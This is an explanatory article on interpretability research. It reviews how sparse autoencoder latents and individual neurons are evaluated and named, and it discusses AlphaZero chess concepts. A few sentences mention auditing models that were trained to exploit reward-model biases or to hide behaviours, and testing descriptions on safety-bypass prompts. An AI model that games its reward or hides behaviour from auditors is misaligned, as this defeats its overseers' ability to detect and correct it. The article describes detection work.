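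Editing one attribute at a time can be easier in text. Changing "she arrived late" to "he arrived late" alters the subject's gender and almost nothing else. Concepts like sarcasm are harder to isolate, since a sarcastic version of a sincere review will usually differ in vocabulary and emphasis too.

The result about dictionary size is the least likely to carry over to language models. These dictionaries were trained on fairly small collections of pictures, and the largest had 4,096 latents, compared with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. On the bird photographs, two kinds of SAE reconstructed new pictures less accurately as they grew, which suggests that they had started to memorise their training data. But absorption also gets worse in larger dictionaries for language models, so the edit test is worth repeating there.

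### Whether a concept sits in one latent

For language models, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose the Feature Monosemanticity Score. It measures how well one latent tracks a labelled concept and how much other latents also know about it. They start with texts of which half contain the concept, and use a decision tree to find the latent that best separates the two halves. They then remove that latent and find the next best. If *a₁* and *a₂* are the accuracies of these two latents, the score is built up as follows:

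isolation = 2 × (a₁ − a₂)

concentration = 1 − (average gain in accuracy from using more latents)

score = a₁ × (isolation + concentration) / 2

If one latent is always right and no other latent is any help, *a₁* is 1, *a₂* is 0.5, and the score is 1.

Härle and colleagues tested SAEs for Llama 3 8B on three labelled datasets, covering toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information such as phone numbers. They compared a plain SAE with a guided one, in which they reserved one latent for each concept and used the labels to train it.

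| Average over the three datasets | Plain SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best latent | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Isolation | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Concentration | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Removing the plain SAE's best latent lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because another latent was nearly as good. On average, the plain SAE needed 41 latents to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's best one. For a few concepts, including usernames and phone numbers, it needed more than 750.

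However, this plain SAE wasn't very sparse. It kept 2,048 of its 24,576 latents active at a time, while most of the SAEs discussed so far keep between a few dozen and a few hundred. With so many active, it isn't surprising that information about each concept was spread across latents.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. If no latent carried any information about a concept, *a₁* would be 0.5, isolation would be 0 and concentration would be 1, since adding more latents would never help. The score would then be 0.25, almost the same as the plain SAE's 0.27, even though the plain SAE's best latent was right 70% of the time. This may help explain why Klotz and colleagues found that the score barely distinguished trained from untrained SAEs on the bird photographs, although it did distinguish them on COCO.

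The guided SAE shows that training can put a labelled concept into one latent, but because the labels determined what that latent learned, this isn't evidence that the language model itself keeps the concept in one place. Even with the labels, the score for toxicity rose only from 0.26 to 0.37. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is several concepts, such as hate speech and profanity, which one latent can't easily cover.

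*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that doesn't require concept labels. The score therefore works on unlabelled data, but without labels it can't show that a latent responds to a human concept.

### A few latents at a time

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs on eight measures. One of these, sparse probing, limits a linear probe to a few latents. With a limit of one, it measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a text's language or a person's profession. Another measure, RAVEL, is a 2024 test of whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related facts. For example, researchers might copy the latents that carry a city's country from a run on Tokyo to a run on Paris. The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French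 as the language spoken there.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, for Gemma 2 2B. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each tested once, that is unlikely to be due to noise.

| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, 5 datasets | 0.72 | 0.035 |
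| Five latents, 5 datasets | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| One latent, 113 datasets | 0.76 | 0.004 |
| Five latents, 113 datasets | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.71 | 0.004 |

The best single latent identifies a concept correctly about three times in four. Guessing between two equally common answers would be right half the time, so the latent is useful but far from a one-to-one match with the concept. The result is also less impressive than it looks, because Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with random, frozen directions did almost as well on sparse probing as the trained one.

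A test can give consistent scores for one SAE and still fail to tell two SAEs apart. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. The differences between versions clearly exceeded chance on only seven of 34 measures. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one latent and with five. On the original sparse probing test with one latent, a different version scored best with each seed. Two other tests in SAEBench could give worse scores to SAEs that had trained for longer.

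RAVEL was among the more reliable tests, but it may simply measure how well an SAE reconstructs the model's activations. Zhang and Wang compared RAVEL scores with how well each SAE preserved the model's predictions when its reconstruction replaced the original activation, and found a rank correlation of 0.97 across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. An SAE that loses the information about a city's country can't be used to change that information, however cleanly its latents separate facts. A low RAVEL score is therefore often a sign of poor reconstruction, and weak evidence about whether each latent stands for one thing.

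### Latents against plain probes

If the aim is only to detect a known concept, an SAE is unnecessary. A linear probe on the original activations can use any direction and all the available information, whereas a latent's direction comes from training to reconstruct the activations as a whole, without any information about the concept.

In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on SAE latents with plain probes on the activations, using the 113 datasets from the newer sparse-probing test. They tested situations where SAEs might have an advantage: few labelled examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Probes on latents did better on some individual datasets but worse overall.

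AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in the same year, gave a similar result. It covers both detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. One of the best detectors simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the difference as a direction. SAE latents were well behind on detection, and prompting the model worked better for steering.

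These results are a strong argument against using latents as detectors when labels are available. They are partly encouraging for identifying concepts in a model, because a probe's success shows that the concept is present in the activations and that one direction is enough to read it. But training an SAE doesn't reliably produce that direction as a single latent.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in a 2026 position paper that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and that poor results on known ones don't count against this use. Zhang and Wang, who discuss the reply, point to studies in which SAEs helped to generate hypotheses and to trace how a model computes its answers. A probe can't discover unknown concepts, because someone has to supply the concept first. Nobody would have trained a probe for "code that shows a program has gone wrong" before seeing a latent that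 fires on misspelt variable names and division by zero.

That division of labour seems right. A researcher can get the idea for a concept from a latent, label some examples, and then train a probe to detect it more accurately. But none of the matching tests measures discovery, because a latent for a real concept that is missing from the list of labels counts as unmatched, just like a latent that represents no concept. The evidence that latents help discover concepts therefore comes from individual successes, and there are failures too, such as the SAE for the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, which had no latent for exploiting known biases.

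### Judging a whole dictionary

A dictionary could contain an excellent latent for every concept on a list and still be a poor set of units, for example if it also had thousands of duplicates. Zhang and Wang derive five requirements for a dictionary as a whole. Four come from their ideal of a one-to-one match between latents and a fixed set of concepts:

- every concept has a latent
- no two latents stand for the same concept
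- no latent stands for two concepts
- every latent stands for some concept

They add that only a few latents should be active on any token, which one-to-one matching doesn't guarantee. A person can't make sense of an explanation that lists a thousand latents, even if each has a perfect name.

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, so Zhang and Wang use indirect measures. For example, they use reconstruction accuracy to measure coverage, and they count two latents as duplicates if their directions overlap by at least 0.7. The requirements can conflict, since among sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents, those with higher reconstruction accuracy tended to have worse descriptions (rank correlation −0.88).

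Averages over a whole dictionary also hide how unevenly its latents are used. In a typical SAE, the ten latents that fire most often supply about 8% of the total activation on a token, and in some SAEs they supply over 30%. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation, averaged over tokens:

dominance = average of (latent's strength / sum of all strengths)

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) tests 20 latents from each quarter of the dominance ranking. A language model describes each latent in at most 15 words, based on 20 passages that strongly activate the latent. The same model then uses the description to rank three new examples, one with high, one with medium and one with low activation. The score is the share of 20 such questions on which the model gets the whole order right. Random guessing would score one in six, or about 17%.

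Ranking tests whether a description captures how strongly a feature activates, which yes-or-no questions miss. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features with known causes of strong and medium activation. For each, they wrote a correct description and one with the two causes swapped. DAME, the ranking method, scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting strengths on a fixed scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. This comparison was bound to favour DAME because both descriptions agree on when the feature activates at all.

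### How big the gap is

Across more than 600 SAEs, the average score was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude that the latents that contribute most to the model's computation are systematically harder to interpret.

The gap is 2.3 percentage points, or about half a question out of 20, and both groups are far above guessing. The p-value is about 7 in 100 million, but with hundreds of SAEs even a small difference can produce a p-value that low. The effect size is small by the usual convention (Cohen's d of 0.28). The dominant quarter did worse in 65% of SAEs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if there were no real difference.

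The average also conceals large differences between kinds of SAE:

| Kind of SAE | Dominant quarter minus the rest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 |
| Top-k | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 |
| Gated | +1.7 |

The gap is large enough to matter for the top three, but it is not significant for the last two. Zhang and Wang think this may be because their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had too many latents active at once. They also tested public SAEs for larger models. The dominant quarter did worse in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42–50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights, which is no more than expected by chance.

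Several checks support the existence of a gap. In one set of 28 SAEs, the gap stayed between 4 and 5 points when the describing model was told it could use up to 60 words. It also persisted when dominant latents were compared with others that fire about equally often. Its size is much less certain. On six SAEs, it ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which of two language models wrote the descriptions and which did the ranking.

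In experiments with artificial data, where the true concepts are known, dominant latents had a higher correlation with their best single concept than other latents did (0.45 compared with 0.27). They correlated even more strongly with "either of two concepts", at 0.62. But when dominant latents fired, their best-matching concept was slightly less reliably present than for other latents, after a correction for how common each concept was. Dominant latents would therefore score better than the rest on a test that looks only for the best match, but worse on one that checks for extra meanings.

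"Contributing most to the model's computation" also overstates what the test measured. Dominance is a latent's share of the SAE's activation, and highly active latents don't always have a strong effect on the output. The results justify checking the most active latents separately before relying on them, as Zhang and Wang recommend, but they don't show that the most important latents in a model are generally hard to name.

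### Different triggers, same effect

Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In the typical SAE, they had 1.64 times as many as the average active latent. Some of these duplicates have similar directions but fire in different places, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, an SAE might have several latents that all add the same "colour" direction to its copy, but each fires only in its own kind of sentence.

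Ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) training does little to prevent two latents from sharing a decoder direction without ever firing together. If two latents had the same encoder weights, they would fire together, and merging them would reduce the penalty for using many latents. Merging latents that never fire together doesn't reduce that penalty. The dictionary still looks healthy on the usual measures because the reconstruction is accurate, few latents are active, and none are dead.

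Zhang and Wang give an example from a top-k SAE for Pythia 160M with 65,536 latents. One latent fires in contexts with "the", and another in contexts with possessives, such as "whose" and the "'s" in "the campaign's". Their directions overlap by 0.74, but their encoder weights overlap by only 0.21. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only seven times.

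To test whether the two latents have the same effect, the researchers used phrases such as "The campaign's central" and "Our main", and kept the 18 on which neither latent was active at the last word. They added each latent's direction to the activation at that word and measured the change in the model's score for "aim" as the next word. The score rose by an average of 0.56 for one latent and 0.61 for the other. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, these increases would multiply the odds of "aim" by about 1.7 and 1.8. Control latents with unrelated directions raised the score by 0.47 less on average.

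This is decent evidence that the two latents have a similar effect on the model, but it comes from one pair and one word, which the researchers chose after some exploration. It is also debatable whether the pair is a fault. If "determiner" is the concept, the dictionary has used two latents where one would do. But most grammar books treat "the" and "possessive" as separate concepts, and if they are, each latent matches one concept and this looks more like ordinary feature splitting. Either way, naming the latents by when they fire would hide that they do much the same thing.

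Nobody knows how often this kind of sharding occurs. On average, 21.5% of latent pairs with closely aligned directions fired in largely separate places. Zhang and Wang showed such pairs to GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, and asked twice whether the two latents covered different parts of one broader concept. It answered yes both times for only 16% of the pairs. For 51%, it answered at least once that there was too little evidence to judge.

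## Whether neurons can be named without a sparse autoencoder

Many problems with latents, such as the choice of dictionary size and the disagreement between seeds, arise because researchers have to train a second network to get them. Neurons are already part of the model, so everyone who opens the same model finds the same ones. Researchers moved away from neurons because most seemed too hard to name, but in the autumn of 2026, researchers at the start-up Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that people can name most of them.

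### The old evidence against neurons

The first large attempt to describe neurons automatically, on GPT-2 XL in 2023, found few interpretable neurons. Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI, puts the share at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

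In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a latent, so the SAE wasn't just reproducing individual neurons.

This comparison is weaker evidence against naming neurons than it looks. The latents came from the residual stream, where the outputs of all the neurons in earlier layers add up. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might combine the outputs of neurons for bridges, San Francisco and the colour orange. Each of those neurons could have an accurate name without correlating strongly with the latent.

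### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire in October 2026, begins by returning to the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which made one of the classifier's neurons famous for responding to both cats and cars. *Zoom In* had ruled out a quality shared by the two, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Testing the neuron on pictures of a V with no cat or car would help settle this.

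Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, in which a car detector feeds several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature across those dog neurons for later use, some later neuron should read that combination of neurons. Cammarata found no such neuron and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Smaller versions of the improved network had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

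Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons in language models by how they grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished neuron would see it respond to a spelling fragment and a phrase with no obvious connection. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and compares the new meanings to offshoots from a branch.

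If a network combines meanings in a neuron through superposition, because they don't interfere, one meaning gives almost no clue to the others. If a neuron grows offshoots, its meanings should be related, and its training history should show how. But the relationship can weaken with every step. After ten steps, a person would need a list of meanings instead of a single name, even if the history explained each one.

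Nameable neurons wouldn't disprove superposition in general. A large model can have over a million neurons that write to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their outputs can't all be perpendicular there, even if every neuron has a clear name. Conversely, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that even perpendicular features can make neurons polysemantic if their directions don't line up with the neurons. With two neurons, feature A might produce activations of (0.8, 0.6) and feature B (0.6, −0.8). These directions are perpendicular, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, yet each neuron responds to both features.

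### Counting poles instead of neurons

Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons' *poles* do a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

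A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because the model computes two weighted sums for each neuron, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. If the gate is 4, SiLU gives about 3.93. Multiplying this by an up value of 2 produces an activation of about 7.9, and an up value of −2 produces about −7.9. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, *w*, and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions.

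Counting poles gives higher rates than counting neurons would. A neuron that is positive on legal terms and negative on football has one role at each pole, but its description has to mention both roles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that 81% of neurons had one main role at each pole.

The figures also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron fires most strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. Cammarata finds that including weak activations mostly adds related subjects like these. In sets examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and the figure covers only strong activations. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because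 it covered only earlier text.

What counts as "one thing" is also a judgement. An auditor could count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Cammarata thinks that little in interpretability depends on this and that *why* things share a neuron matters much more. That is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but someone naming a neuron needs to know whether "the Titanic" is enough or the name has to cover steam engines.

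Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

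### Removing weak activations

In November, Goodfire published more detailed results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero.

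This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average. Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description that is right about those extremes covers most of what the neuron does.

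Weak activations may still be meaningful despite the small average increase in loss. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. For safety research, such rare failures could matter more than the average.

A neuron's weaker activations may also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons closely associated with one concept consistently respond to others, and that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation with little overlap. Suppose a neuron activates at about 3 on texts about music and about 8 on texts about law. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would call it a law neuron and miss its response to music.

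Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
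|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron in the largest model had a perfect name, a full account of one token would require 286,000 names.

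Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes all its active neurons. Besides the experts that the router chooses, it has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including the shared expert raises the proportion of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. (This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 832 of 4,608 is 18%.) However, when inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough.

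The router may also make neurons look more selective. If it sends an expert mostly numbers, for example, every neuron in that expert will respond mostly to numbers. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed.

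Explaining a single answer may take far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons to trace circuits, the connected parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. A circuit for naming a country's capital can leave out neurons that the model needs for the rest of the text.

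### Grouping activations into modes

Tigges and colleagues decide how many functions a neuron has by looking at its connections before they consider the meaning of the text. They trace which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later parts of the model use it, which together form a subcircuit. They then group similar subcircuits and describe each group, called a *mode* of the neuron, in words.

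Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effect was far larger than the others'. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. For instance, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

A neuron's modes can explain why it responds to texts that seem unrelated. For example, a neuron might respond to both shipwrecks and fishing because in both cases it helps the model predict "boat". Sorting the passages by topic would suggest two meanings, but the later layers might use the neuron the same way each time. The model might also use one neuron differently in two passages on the same topic.

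So the number of modes isn't a count of human concepts. It also depends on how similar researchers decide two subcircuits must be to belong to the same group. Tigges and colleagues treat similarity of meaning as a secondary question because people can disagree about what makes a single concept.

When researchers instead group the texts that strongly activate a neuron according to meaning, they often find several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates these meanings and revises the description of each. On three open models, these descriptions tracked activations better than descriptions written in one pass. This suggests that one short phrase is often not the best description even of a neuron's strong activations. The finding is compatible with Goodfire's results, since a single mode can cover several topics.

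A neat set of modes should also be compared with a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Many interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the model, can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline for their modes, which helps to distinguish results specific to neurons from those that any direction would give.

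### Predicting and replacing a neuron's activations

Tigges and colleagues had language-model agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it. A separate model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this an easy test, because it contains few near misses. Even so, a judge with 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

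The second test is more demanding. The researchers remove the neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that another model has simulated from the description. The score is:

damage recovered = damage that the simulated activations undo / most damage that could be undone

The average score was 73%, measured only on strong activations. If removing a neuron did 100 units of damage, at most 60 of which could be undone, and the simulated activations undid 44, the score would be 44/60, or 73%, even though 56 units of damage would remain. Unlike a correlation, this score gives the most weight to mistakes that affect the model's predictions. It is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do, but it doesn't measure how well they cover weaker ones.

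The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. This shows that they had found something that drives the neurons, not just a coincidence in the collection. But a description can be too narrow and still lead to such a text. An agent that believed a neuron for bridges in general was only for the Golden Gate Bridge could write a paragraph full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge and get a record activation.

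Neurons may be easiest to predict on ordinary documents. testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Another suggested test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

### What a neuron adds to the output

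*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) names neurons by what they contribute to a model's output instead of by what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same list *w*, so its contribution may be simpler than the varied texts that activate it.

To put that contribution into words, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic developed. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how it works in a set of experiments on open models. One makes a small change to the residual stream at some layer and records how the final layer changes in response. Averaging the responses over many prompts and positions gives a table of numbers, *J*, for that layer. Each token in the vocabulary then gets a score:

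score = the token's output numbers · (J w)

Liu and Deng's output score compares a direction directly with a token's output numbers. The J-lens also accounts for how later layers usually change the direction. In the made-up two-dimensional model from earlier, "San" has the output numbers (0.9, 0.1) and "Francisco" has (0.2, 0.8). A neuron that writes (1, 0) gets a direct score of 0.9 for "San" and 0.2 for "Francisco". But if the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), its J-lens scores are 0.1 for "San" and 0.8 for "Francisco", so the neuron actually promotes "Francisco".

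Because *J* is an average, the J-lens can miss an effect that occurs only in unusual contexts. Anthropic also found that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups the activations, fits a separate table to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron has one meaning if judged by its output, even though its triggers have at least two unrelated meanings.

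The 1% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic in the usual sense. The John neuron isn't evidence against the figure, and neither would be a neuron whose positive and negative poles promote unrelated words, because the two poles are never active on the same token.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing throughout a model by moving outputs to other layers. They found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This makes names more useful, because researchers can compare neurons from different layers without translating between them.

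Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. For example, a model's knowledge that Bexley is in London might depend on neurons for London, Kent and local councils. Each neuron has a readable name, but none holds the fact alone, so a list of names doesn't explain how the model combines them.

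Names of this kind are already fairly useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the texts that activate them, their descriptions and their J-lens scores. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

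A neuron can have one clear function that doesn't match any concept people use. "Adds the word John" is a short, accurate description of what the neuron in Llama does. But the password cracker and the Gospel writer share only a name, and nobody could use the description to predict which of the many texts about people called John will activate the neuron. For the neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself", even the function is hard to put in one phrase, although each step in its growth is easy to follow.

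## When people and models do not share a concept

The category "adds the word John" is easy to state, although nobody had it before Shone and Dunlap examined that neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect many of a model's concepts to be harder to put into words. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. They argue that many concepts lie outside the overlap, and that even those that seem shared would turn out to differ on close inspection.

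Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a neuron that OpenAI described in 2017. It became known as the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked fairly well whether a film review was positive. They would give its concept a new label, "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", because a familiar word encourages researchers to assume, without checking, that the model's concept matches the human one.

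That is good advice, but the paper assumes that human and machine concepts differ and doesn't demonstrate it. A poor match between a unit and its label isn't enough to show a difference, because the unit may fail to capture a concept the model has. For example, the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", yet Gemma 2 2B can spell the word.

The claim is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any machine concept, but they argue that long descriptions are awkward to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. English speakers can learn what the Dutch word *gezelligheid* means (a sense of warmth and cosiness, often shared with friends), even though English has no exact equivalent.

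### Chess ideas taught without names

The best evidence that a machine can have concepts people lack comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

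They assumed that a concept is a direction *v* in activation space, and that AlphaZero sometimes prefers one line of play to another because the preferred line has more of some concept. They therefore looked for a *v* that satisfies, at every step *t* of the two lines,

v · (activation on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activation on the rejected line)

For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers chose the direction that satisfies all the conditions and whose entries have the smallest total size, so that it uses as little of the activation as possible. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version also needs some margin. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

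Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving them. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the rest. This second filter is a loose test of novelty, because an idea that grandmasters know but seldom use might also pass.

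The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

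| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because those results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven.

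The grandmasters may also have improved simply because seeing a dozen surprising solutions led them to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think top players, who search for such moves anyway, are less susceptible to it. The researchers compared their AI students with students taught from random AlphaZero positions. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have helped settle the question.

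One concept shows how hard these ideas are to name. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare for pushing a pawn away from its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

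Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. That description would fit much good chess, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. The grandmasters never saw a label for any of the concepts. If they learned this one, they learned it from examples, as people learn many concepts, and a name would have added little. But the direction might combine several ideas, in which case there is no single concept to name.

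### Reasons to expect shared concepts

AlphaZero also provides evidence that models and people can share concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. AlphaZero did not learn from human games, so the most likely explanation is that these concepts are useful for playing chess.

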